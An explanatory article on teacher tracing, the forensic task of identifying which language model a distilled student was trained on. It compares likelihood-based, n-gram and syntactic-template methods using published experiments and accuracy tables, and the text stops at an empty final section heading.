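# Teacher Tracing: Identifying Which Language Model a Distilled Student Learned From

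## What teacher tracing is and what it looks for

Teacher tracing is the attempt to work out, by examining a language model, which other model's outputs it was trained on. It is also called teacher attribution or distillation attribution. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the replies, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

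Much distillation is done openly. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites OLMo 2, an openly documented model whose developers fine-tuned it (trained it further after its main training) on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. But providers now forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of the providers' models, and a released model does not by itself show what data it was trained on.

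*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem in the form that later work has used. An investigator has a student model and a finite list of possible teachers, called the candidate pool, and must name the teacher without access to the data that passed between the two models. The paper's motivating case is a start-up that distills a large proprietary model's summarization skill into a small model and sells the result as a paid service, which may violate the terms of service of the large model's provider. The provider can buy summaries like any other customer but cannot look at the start-up's training files, so its evidence has to come from the summaries. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that developers typically distill from a limited number of proprietary models, so the pool in such a case can be short.

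### Likelihoods, n-grams and templates

One place to look for a trace is in probabilities. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it gives a probability to every token that might come next. An investigator can feed it a finished text and record the probability it gave to each token that did come next. These are the token likelihoods. Two summary figures recur in the literature:

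loss = −(1/n) × the sum, over all n tokens, of log p(token | the tokens before it)

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values mean better prediction. A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text, and one that gives every token a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Wadhwa and colleagues found that low perplexity on a student's text does not reliably identify its teacher, even though models tend to have low perplexity on text they generated themselves.

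Teacher tracing can also examine wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items, so "the model" and "model learned" are both word 2-grams. Word n-grams depend on the subject of the text, so two summaries of one court case will share "the defendant" and "the appeal" whichever models produced them.

Grammar depends less on a text's topic. A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word with its grammatical category, such as determiner, noun or adjective. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) used a tagger with the 36 labels of the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme that separates, for instance, past-tense from present-tense verbs. They define a template as a sequence of tags that occurs in a body of text at least a minimum number of times, which the researcher chooses.

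Two short sentences show what tagging keeps and what it throws away:

| Determiner | Noun | Past-tense verb | Determiner | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | model | learned | the | task |
| A | student | copied | this | style |

The sentences share no words, so comparing their word n-grams finds no overlap, but they have the same sequence of five part-of-speech tags. That sequence contains two overlapping runs of four tags, determiner-noun-verb-determiner and noun-verb-determiner-noun. Each run occurs once in each sentence, so if a template must occur at least twice, this corpus has two four-tag templates.

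Real templates are often longer and more recognizable. Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the OLMo line, summarize film reviews, and the eight-tag pattern of "The film has also been praised for its" appeared 56 times in 500 summaries.

They compared nine models with human writers on this task. On average, 95% of the models' summaries contained at least one six-tag template, against 38% of the human texts (the average of 46% for professional summaries and 29% for the source reviews). For news, the models averaged about 90% and the human summaries 36%. Increasing the randomness of OLMo-7B's word choice, the usual remedy for repetitive output, barely changed its rate on film reviews.

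Length explains some of this, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. In summaries of film reviews, all nine models still used more templates per word than the human writers, but the margin varied widely. The human rate was 0.040, compared with 0.041 for GPT-4o and 0.151 for Llama-3-70B. The gap nearly disappeared in medical evidence reviews, which are formulaic whoever writes them. Templates appeared in 83% of the human texts and 88% of the models' texts, and only two of the nine models used more templates per word than the humans did.

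Tracing needs templates that the candidate teachers use at different rates, and the student must have picked up those rates from its teacher. A template that two candidates repeat about equally often is almost no help in choosing between them, even if both use it a lot. For example, the sequence adjective, noun, conjunction, adjective, noun appeared 83 times in OLMo-7B's 500 summaries and 90 times in those of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral.

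### Why a student might share its teacher's constructions

We can expect the student to pick up the teacher's phrasing because fine-tuning on the teacher's replies raises the probability the student gives to each successive token in them. The start-up wants only the skill of summarizing, but the training procedure cannot separate that skill from the phrasing, so the student learns both.

Shaib and colleagues provide some support for this by looking for the source of a model's templates in its training data. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could find the most common six-tag sequences in a sample of 10 billion tokens. About three quarters of the templates in OLMo's output were among them, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The model also learned the templates early. In the first saved version, after 4 billion tokens of training, its average perplexity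 was around 200 on text matching the templates and around 500 on other text.

This finding both helps and complicates teacher tracing. If models reproduce the templates that are frequent in their training text, a student trained on a teacher's text should reproduce the teacher's templates. But OLMo learned most of its templates during its initial training on general text, and later fine-tuning did not overwrite them. A student therefore already has templates of its own before distillation, and candidate teachers trained on similar web data will share many of theirs. Wadhwa and colleagues list such shared patterns among the things that could obscure a teacher's signal.

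Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two different base models, Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Google's Gemma2-9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They then fine-tuned one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier separated the copies with 98.9% accuracy. In these cases the source of the fine-tuning text affected the student's style more than the base model did. The classifiers worked on whole responses, so the results don't show how much of what the students inherited is grammatical.

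### Neighbouring questions

Teacher tracing tries to identify the model a student learned from, using text the investigator already knows the student generated. It is easy to confuse with authorship attribution, which tries to identify the model that generated a text.

Authorship attribution is easier than teacher tracing when the classifier has trained on similar text and the same model versions. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source of a response with 97.1% accuracy among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported 99.7% accuracy among five model families when their system had trained on the same kinds of text and model versions. Accuracy was 74.3% when both were new.

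The two questions overlap when an authorship detector mistakes a student's text for its teacher's. This may happen if the student has absorbed enough of the teacher's style, and the mistake is then a possible clue to the teacher's identity. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a case of this kind. When asked to name the source of texts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 attributed nearly all those from the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, although it had correctly identified most texts from two earlier Kimi releases.

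A student model can usually still be told apart from its teacher. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave both models in each of three teacher–student pairs the same 799 prompts, then trained a simple classifier to identify which of the two had written a response. Using features of layout, grammar, wording and meaning together, the classifier was right 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only features of grammar and vocabulary statistics, it was right 69.5%, 68.0% and 99.4% of the time, respectively.

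The Llama student was easier to distinguish from its teacher than any two of the ordinary Llama models in the study were from each other. So an investigator cannot expect a student's text to match its teacher's, even in grammar. Tracing only requires the student to be closer to its teacher than to the other candidates.

Other research tests whether one model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, descend from another's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. They explicitly count two models as independent even if developers distilled one from the other's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, got its starting weights from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher, so a test of weights should trace it to Qwen and a teacher-tracing method should trace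 it to DeepSeek-R1.

The kind of evidence a method uses does not determine which question it addresses. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by fine-tuning, using only their outputs on random prompts.

Finally, watermark detection looks for a statistical mark that the provider planted in its model's outputs, while teacher tracing relies on patterns that nobody planted. Watermark detection can work only if the provider planted the mark before the suspected copying took place.

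### What the investigator has to work with

Methods differ in how much access to the student they require. The least demanding use only text, so the investigator sends the same prompts to the student and to every candidate teacher and compares the replies. Many commercial services allow outsiders to do no more than this. Wadhwa and colleagues' template method and Jang and colleagues' method both work this way.

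Other methods need the student's token likelihoods. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, feed each candidate's replies to the student and measure the loss. They also require a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the student, ideally from before the distillation, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose candidate A's replies have a loss of 1.0 under the student and 1.1 under the earlier version, while candidate B's have 1.4 and 1.9. B is the better suspect, even though A's replies have the lower loss under the student, because B's loss fell by 0.5 between the two versions and A's by only 0.1. If no checkpoint from before the distillation is available, Rawat and colleagues suggest an older or smaller model of the same family, which is a looser baseline.

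The methods that need the most access require the student's weights. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that these weights are public and that the candidate teachers answer queries through an ordinary interface. Because no training data is available for testing, the method for image classifiers trains a generator to produce artificial images that the student classifies with high confidence and that match statistics stored inside the student. Computing those statistics requires the weights. The method then shows the images to the student and every candidate, and chooses the candidate whose outputs agree best with the student's.

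For classifiers of small photographs, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates 87% to 89% of the time with 100 images, depending on how it measured agreement. It also did well on text-to-image models. It became unreliable when matching the teacher made up less than half of the student's training objective. Shi and colleagues left language models to future work, so their results show what access to weights can offer in principle but provide little evidence about the start-up's summarizer.

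Closed-set methods, such as the template classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, assume that the true teacher is in the candidate pool and always name one of the candidates. This can produce a misleading result when the true source is missing. In an experiment on authorship attribution, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on five models, leaving out Grok, and then gave it Grok's responses. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier could not have given the right answer, yet the lopsided result would have looked like a confident finding to anyone who did not know that Grok was missing.

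An open-set method can return "none of these". In the version by Jang and colleagues, the investigator accepts the best candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. This guards against false acceptance, which is naming a teacher when the true one is absent from the pool or when there was no teacher at all. A stricter margin reduces false acceptances but misses some real teachers. Even with a large pool, successive releases of one model, or models distilled from one another, may write too much alike for any method to tell them apart. Jang and colleagues take "none of these" to mean only that the present evidence supports no candidate, so one of the candidates may still have supplied training text at some earlier stage.

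## The 2025 experiment: grammar as a trace of the teacher

Wadhwa and colleagues tested their template method on students they had trained themselves, so they knew each student's true teacher. Every student started as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. The five candidate teachers were far larger: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, Mistral-7B and Mixtral from Mistral, and Gemma2-9B from Google. The researchers chose models with public weights so that others could repeat the work. With five candidates, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

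The tasks came from seven public datasets. Three are for summarizing news articles (CNN-DailyMail), biomedical research papers (SumPubMed) and collections of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes). Three contain multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), elementary science (OpenbookQA) and the relations between physical quantities such as speed and heat (QuaRel). The seventh, Alpaca, is a mixed collection of instructions, of which the researchers used 10,000.

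All five teachers produced training text for every dataset. For summaries and instructions, the student learned from the teacher's reply unchanged. For multiple-choice questions, the teachers wrote reasoning for the correct answer, and the student learned to produce both the reasoning and the answer. Researchers often distill question answering this way because it improves the student. It also gives an investigator whole sentences to examine, whereas the answer alone would contain almost no grammar.

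### Why perplexity and similarity failed

Wadhwa and colleagues found that a teacher's perplexity was not consistently low on the text of a student that imitates it. On summaries of film reviews, Gemma's perplexity was much higher for the student that had learned from it, though one might expect it to be lower.

One problem is that any capable model can easily predict some texts, whoever wrote them. Rawat and colleagues used a reference checkpoint for this reason.

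Another likely problem is that the candidates do not all split text into the same tokens, which by itself changes the perplexity. Suppose two models give a sentence the same total probability, with a negative natural logarithm of 24. The model that splits the sentence into 12 tokens has a loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the one that splits it into 10 tokens has a loss of 2.4 per token and a perplexity of about 11.

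The researchers also compared the students' texts directly with the candidates' texts, using two measures of similarity. The simpler one compares how often each word appears in the two texts, ignoring word order. The other, BERTScore, uses the language model BERT to represent each word in its context, then matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so paraphrases can also score as similar.

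These are the scores for students whose true teacher was Llama3-8B:

| Candidate | OpenbookQA: words | OpenbookQA: BERTScore | Alpaca: words | Alpaca: BERTScore | CNN-DailyMail: words | CNN-DailyMail: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (true teacher) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
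| Mixtral | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The true teacher has the highest score in only one of the six columns, the one for word counts on news summaries. On Alpaca, its BERTScore ranks fourth of five. An investigator who chose the most similar candidate would have named Llama3-70B or one of the Mistral models in most of these comparisons.

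Across all the students, similarity scores were little better than guessing at identifying the teacher. For each candidate teacher, Wadhwa and colleagues trained a classifier to separate that candidate from the other four using only a similarity score. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true match receives a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.53 and averaged about 0.52.

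The subject of the text probably explains much of this failure. Most of the words that a similarity score counts are ones any model would use on that subject, and only a few differ between models.

### How the template classifier works

The method that did better replaces the words with their grammatical tags and learns which patterns are typical of each candidate. It has four steps:

1. Collect texts from the candidate teachers, tag every word with its part of speech, and find the 50 most common templates that are four tags long.
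2. Turn each text into a list of 50 ones and zeros, with a one wherever the text contains the template and a zero wherever it doesn't.
3. Train a logistic regression on the teachers' texts to predict which teacher wrote each one.
4. Apply the trained classifier to the student's texts, and read its prediction as the name of the student's teacher.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. For each candidate k, it learns one weight for every template and one constant, and adds them up for the text in question:

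score(k) = constant(k) + the sum, over all 50 templates, of weight(k, template) × (1 if the template is present, otherwise 0)

It then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability(k) = e^score(k) / the sum of e^score over all candidates

In an invented example with two candidate teachers and constants of zero, a text contains one template, weighted 1.2 for Mistral and −0.4 for Gemma. The classifier would give Mistral a probability of about 83% and Gemma about 17%. The real classifier uses 50 templates to compute five scores, so no single construction has to be unique to one teacher.

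The classifier never trains on text from a student. This suits a real investigation, because the investigator can buy or generate text from every candidate but has no collection of students with known teachers. It also means that a wrong prediction could arise because the candidates' grammar is too similar to tell apart or because the student did not pick up enough of its teacher's grammar. Wadhwa and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on the teachers' own texts, which would help to separate these causes.

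The choice of features also has drawbacks. The most common templates are not necessarily the ones that differ most between candidates, and marking each template as one or zero discards how often a text repeats it. Text length may also affect the result. Longer texts contain more templates and so have more ones in their lists. If students copy their teacher's length, the classifier could partly be matching them by length. The researchers report no test that rules this out. Length alone was a weak clue in the experiments of Rawat and colleagues. It identified the right teacher for 7 of 19 students, while guessing among the four candidates would average about 5.

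### Results on the seven datasets

Wadhwa and colleagues compared the template classifier with a logistic regression on word n-grams of one to four words and with a classifier based on BERT. The table gives their accuracies, with the difference between templates and n-grams added in the last column:

| Dataset | BERT | Word n-grams | Templates | Templates minus n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
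| SumPubMed | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 | +0.03 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | +0.10 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 | +0.13 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 | +0.03 |
| QuaRel | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| Alpaca | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.60 | +0.06 |

All three methods beat guessing on every dataset. Templates have the highest accuracy on six of the seven, but most of their advantage comes from CommonsenseQA, Rotten Tomatoes and QuaRel. On the other four, the top two methods are within 0.03 of each other. The researchers report no margins of error, but with 1,000 test texts, an accuracy near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way. The differences on those four datasets are therefore too small to show which method is better.

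Although word similarity failed, even an n-gram classifier that used only single words, ignoring their order, reached accuracies of 0.29 to 0.53. A classifier can learn to give words about the subject weights near zero and rely on a few phrases that one teacher overuses, whereas a raw similarity score cannot. So the experiment supports the conclusion that both words and grammar contain information about the teacher, and that grammar contains somewhat more on some tasks.

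The size of that advantage varies with the number of texts in the test. In their discussion, Wadhwa and colleagues give accuracies of 0.68 for templates and 0.61 for n-grams on SumPubMed, and 0.67 and 0.48 on CommonsenseQA. These differ from the figures in their main table because they come from a test with 50 texts per dataset, while the main table matches a test with 1,000. The appendix reports both, along with tests with 200 and 2,000. On CommonsenseQA, templates lead by 0.19 with 50 texts and by 0.13 with 1,000. On Alpaca, n-grams lead by 0.04 with 50 texts and by 0.01 with 1,000, and the methods tie with 2,000.

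The researchers' figures don't support their further claim that the advantage of templates becomes more pronounced as the number of test texts grows. Averaged over the seven datasets, the lead is about 0.09 with 50 texts, 0.04 with 200, and 0.06 with both 1,000 and 2,000. The larger tests are more reliable, because results from 50 texts vary a great deal by chance.

### From single outputs to a verdict on a model

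These accuracies are for single outputs. An accuracy of 0.60 means that the classifier named the right teacher for 60% of the summaries or answers across all students. The larger tests in the appendix measure this percentage more precisely, but they still score each text separately. An investigator, however, needs one answer about one suspect model, and can use as many of its outputs as the budget allows.

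The obvious way to get one is a vote, in which the investigator classifies many outputs and names the candidate that comes up most often. This works extremely well if the errors are independent. If the classifier is right on 60% of a student's outputs and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four candidates, 200 outputs will give the true teacher about 120 votes and each of the others about 20. Even if every mistake went to the same wrong candidate, the true teacher would win more than 99% of the time. At 0.51, the lowest template accuracy in the table above, an even spread would still give the true teacher about 102 votes and each rival about 25.

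Errors on the outputs of one student are unlikely to be independent, however. If the student's grammar resembles the wrong teacher's, the classifier will tend to repeat the same mistake. An average over several students can hide this. Wadhwa and colleagues give no breakdown by teacher, so the figures here are only illustrative. An average accuracy of 0.60 could come from five students at 0.60 each, in which case a vote would probably identify all five teachers, or from four students at 0.70 and one at 0.20. For the fifth student, 200 outputs might give 40 votes to the true teacher and 100 to one wrong candidate, and collecting 2,000 outputs would make the wrong answer look more certain.

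The same average could also arise in another way, because the pool contains two pairs of related models. Suppose a classifier always recognized the company behind the teacher but could only guess between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and between Mistral-7B and Mixtral. It would be right every time for Gemma's student and half the time for the other four, which also averages 0.60. A vote would then reliably identify the company, but its choice between two related models would be close to chance. This could still be useful to a company that only wants to know whether a student learned from any of its models.

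Related models are hard to separate by style. Modarres and colleagues tried to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3.1-70B, slightly later versions of the two Llama teachers, using features of grammar and vocabulary. Their classifier was right for 58% of responses, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding features of layout, wording and meaning raised this only to 61%. The test used the models' own responses. A student's responses are likely to be harder to trace to the right teacher, because the student imitates its teacher imperfectly.

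In a real test, too, the average accuracy hid a complete failure on one teacher. Rawat and colleagues tried a simple word n-gram comparison on 19 students of three teachers. It chose the right teacher for 47% of the students, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. But it was right for all seven students of Llama-3.3-70B, two of the six students of Qwen-3-8B, and none of the six students of GPT-OSS-120B. The template method showed a similar weakness in later tests by Jang and colleagues, where adding prompts did not correct its wrong verdicts.

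### Limits of the experiment

Wadhwa and colleagues describe their accuracies as well above chance but far from perfect, and call the practical implications "a bit unclear". They identify the method's closed-set design as its main restriction. Every student in the experiment had learned from one of the five candidates, so the results do not measure false acceptance.

Besides the patterns that candidates share, the researchers list three conditions that could weaken the teacher's trace. The developer may train the student further after distillation, add other data to the teacher's text, or use several teachers at once. The experiment included none of these, since each student had one teacher and the researchers examined it straight after distillation. A commercial developer could easily do all three, even without meaning to hide the source. To improve the modest accuracy, the researchers suggest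 combining grammar with other evidence, such as the meaning of the texts.

Using GPT-2 as the student is another limitation, but it has an advantage. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages from before 2018, when language models had written almost none of the web, so a GPT-2 student cannot have learned any candidate teacher's style before the experiment began. If its text resembles Mistral's afterwards, distillation is the natural explanation.

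An investigator can rarely assume this about a current model. Rawat and colleagues think most leading models may already have learned from one another's outputs, and they had to account for this when choosing their own teacher–student pairs. Suppose a developer starts from a model that has already absorbed a lot of ChatGPT's text and then distills it from Llama. Its grammar may contain traces of both, and the classifier could name ChatGPT even though the recent distillation used Llama.

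Current models are also much more capable than GPT-2, so they may reproduce a teacher's constructions more faithfully, which could help the investigator. The 2025 accuracies could therefore be higher or lower than those for a modern student, and finding out which requires tests on modern students.

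## Later tests on students whose teacher is known

In 2026, two research groups tested new methods on modern students whose teachers they knew. Rawat and colleagues developed DistillDetect, which uses token likelihoods. Jang and colleagues developed SCOUT, which compares grammar, as the 2025 classifier does. Jang and colleagues also ran DistillDetect and the 2025 classifier on the same students as SCOUT, and this comparison is the main evidence on how well the 2025 classifier works outside its original experiment.

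### Correcting likelihoods with a reference checkpoint

DistillDetect scores each candidate by how much better the student predicts its replies than the reference checkpoint does:

score(k) = loss of k's text under the reference − loss of k's text under the student

The highest score wins, so a candidate gets no credit for text that was already easy to predict.

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each on about 1,000 math responses from one of three teachers (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B). They kept the 19 students whose math scores improved, and added Gemma-3-27B as a fourth candidate that had taught none of them. DistillDetect identified the right teacher for all 19. Raw likelihood, without the reference, identified it for only 2, fewer than the 5 or so expected from guessing.

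In a test with one small Qwen model, the true teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples for each of the three teachers. DistillDetect also named all 19 teachers correctly when the researchers used programming prompts, although the students had learned from math.

The method did equally well on seven released models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, picking R1 from ten candidates every time. DeepSeek made six of the models, and other researchers made the seventh, s1.1-32B. Rawat and colleagues did not know what prompts or procedures DeepSeek had used.

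That success depended on R1's reasoning, the long working it writes out before it answers. When the researchers gave DistillDetect only R1's final answers, it identified R1 as the teacher of none of the seven. On one set of math prompts, R1's replies average 3,578 words with the working and 225 without it, so the final answers probably contain little of what the students learned to imitate.

Rawat and colleagues see this as a limitation for closed models that hide their reasoning, but the test does not quite reproduce that case. A developer who distills such a model can train only on the text customers see, and an investigator can obtain the same kind of text.

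The reference also has to resemble the student. For students that started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and learned from GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy was 100% when the reference was that same starting model and 0% when it was Llama-3.2-3B, the version without instruction training.

DistillDetect is less reliable when "none of these" is also a possible result. In this open-set test, it accepts the leading candidate only if that candidate's lead over the runner-up clearly exceeds a threshold on two separate sets of prompts. It accepted the right teacher for all 12 students of Qwen and GPT-OSS, but for only 1 of the 7 students of Llama. Llama had ranked first for all seven in the closed-set test, but its lead was usually too small to pass the threshold.

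Rawat and colleagues also removed each student's true teacher from the pool, so that the right response was to reject every candidate. Across the tests with and without the true teacher, 82.9% of the decisions to accept or reject were correct when the threshold came from other students of the same teachers. This fell to 60.5% when the threshold came only from students of other teachers, while guessing would give 50%. False acceptances rose from none to 5 of the 19 students.

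According to the researchers, this is because the size of the lead depends much more on the teacher than on the student. An investigator does not know the teacher and so cannot choose a threshold to suit it.

One alternative is to calibrate the test for a single suspected teacher. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some extra models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then used both groups to judge whether a suspect's likelihoods indicated distillation. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B suspects, the test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. But the comparison group had not learned from any other teacher, so this does not show that the test can distinguish Qwen's students from another model's.

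### How SCOUT compares grammar

SCOUT needs only text, not likelihoods or a reference checkpoint. It counts all runs of three, four or five part-of-speech tags in the first 2,000 characters of each response. It averages these counts over all of a candidate's responses to get the candidate's profile, then drops the 15% of patterns whose rates differ least between candidates. The 2025 classifier instead records whether each of 50 templates is present and classifies each text separately.

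Next, it measures the distance between each of the student's responses and each profile. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is zero when the remaining patterns occur in the same proportions in both.

A small distance can still mislead, because some candidates write in a way that is close to everyone's. SCOUT corrects for this by treating the other candidates as examples of models that did not learn from the candidate in question:

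score(k) = (student's average distance from k − other candidates' average distance from k) / spread of the other candidates' distances from k

SCOUT names the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose a student's average distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.45 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B, both with a spread of 0.05. A's score is then −0.4 and B's is −3, so SCOUT names B. The student is slightly closer to A than to B, but so is almost every other model, and the student is unusually close to B. SCOUT abstains if the two lowest scores differ by less than a threshold.

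The patterns that distinguish the candidate teachers are often easy to recognize, and students write with the same patterns as their teachers. Llama-3.3-70B writes headings such as "Step 2: Recall the", Qwen-3-8B often writes "First, let me", and GPT-OSS-120B leaves out subjects, as in "Thus answer:".

Some of this comes from layout, because the tagger also labels the symbols that mark headings and formulas. When Jang and colleagues removed those symbols, nine of Qwen's ten most distinctive patterns stayed the same, but none of Llama's did. All 19 students in their math test were still closer to their true teacher, relative to the other candidates, than their base models had been.

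The researchers also tested whether SCOUT was only matching response length. Counting characters identified the teacher for every GPT-OSS student but for no Qwen student, whereas SCOUT identified it for all 19 students.

### The 2025 classifier on modern models

Jang and colleagues' first comparison used twelve public models that various developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled models. Ten of the twelve had received no new R1 text in that training. Each method chose among ten candidates, using two sets of math prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. The researchers also asked two general-purpose language models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Solar Pro 4, to pick the candidate with the most similar style. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method traced to R1:

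| Method | Math: OpenMathInstruct | Math: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 template classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, with the original base model as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, with the R1-distilled model as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
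| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On math prompts, the 2025 classifier did better than chance but worse than a language model that judged style. It identified the teacher from a single response 42% and 47% of the time in the two math sets, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues had reported 51% to 71% in the original experiment, which had only five candidates.

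On conversation prompts, the classifier was right for 25% and 22% of single responses. This is better than guessing, but for eleven of the twelve models a wrong candidate scored higher on average than the correct one. Later training alone doesn't explain this, because the classifier also failed to identify R1 as the teacher of the two R1-distilled models that the twelve descend from.

DistillDetect's results depend on the reference model. If the reference was distilled from R1, the method measures only what changed after that distillation, so most of R1's influence cancels out.

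SCOUT's success on conversation depended on its correction for how close the candidates are to one another. Without the correction, using the same distances, SCOUT picked R1 for only 2 of the 12 models on OASST1 and 1 of the 12 on Dolly.

However, these twelve models share one teacher and descend from two distilled models, so they are not independent tests. A method that always named R1 would also be right every time. To check for this, the researchers tested the two base models from before the distillation, and SCOUT did not name R1 for either. This is some evidence that SCOUT doesn't always name R1, but two models are a small sample.

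### When the true teacher is missing

For their second comparison, Jang and colleagues trained their own students. They followed Rawat and colleagues' recipe to make 19 math students, then made 19 conversation students in a similar way. They tested each student with its teacher in the pool and again with the teacher removed.

The 2025 classifier has no way to abstain, so the researchers added one. It now accepted its first choice only if that candidate's probability was far enough above the runner-up's. These are the numbers of students, out of 19, for which each method accepted a candidate:

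| Method | Math: right teacher accepted | Math: false acceptance after removal | Conversation: right teacher accepted | Conversation: false acceptance after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 template classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

On math prompts, the 2025 classifier gave 14 correct verdicts, but it also named a wrong teacher for 11 students when the right one was missing. An investigator would therefore have little reason to trust a name it gave on math prompts. On conversation prompts, it made no false acceptances but missed 8 of the 19 real teachers.

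The DistillDetect figures come from Jang and colleagues' re-run and differ from those Rawat and colleagues reported, which were 13 correct acceptances and no false ones for their math students under the same kind of threshold.

SCOUT was also less accurate with unfamiliar teachers. In the math test, 97% of its separate decisions on the two prompt sets were correct when the threshold came from students of the same teachers, but only 76% were correct when the teacher was new. It still made no false acceptances, partly because it accepts a teacher only when the results from both prompt sets match.

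A further test used 21 larger students, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold chosen afterwards to allow no false acceptances, SCOUT identified the teacher of 20 students and the 2025 classifier identified the teacher of 11.

SCOUT's results depend on how many of the shared patterns it drops. When it dropped 10% or 15%, it traced all twelve R1 descendants correctly on every prompt set and made no false acceptances. When it dropped 25%, it identified R1 as the teacher of only one of the twelve on OASST1 and falsely accepted a teacher for 13 of the 19 math students. When it dropped 5%, it identified R1 for five of the twelve on OASST1. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe 10% to 15% as a stable range. But they established that range on the same models they used to evaluate the method, so the setting still needs testing on new models.

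### Close relatives in the candidate pool

Related models are hard to tell apart by style, as Modarres and colleagues found, and Jang and colleagues tested what this means for teacher tracing. They took seven models that had learned from R1 and traced each one twice, first with the usual ten candidates and then with the other six R1-taught models added to the pool. The number of models traced to R1 fell sharply for the methods that use only text:

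| Method | Ten candidates | Sixteen candidates, including six relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 template classifier | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| SCOUT | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| DistillDetect | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Adding the relatives introduces competing candidates that write much like R1's other students. It also weakens SCOUT's correction, which assumes that the other candidates show how close a model would be to R1 if it had not learned from R1. The weaker correction cannot be the whole explanation, because the uncorrected distances also led to R1 for only one of the seven students.

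DistillDetect probably did better because these students had trained on R1's own text. Text from another R1 student only approximates R1's, so distillation should have reduced the students' loss on it by less. DistillDetect has this advantage only with the right reference checkpoint, which an outside investigator may not have.

A text-only match is therefore more reliable evidence about a group of related models than about one particular model. If a method matched the text to another R1 student, the result could still correctly suggest R1's influence, but an investigator who took it literally would accuse the wrong model.

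### Whether the trace lasts

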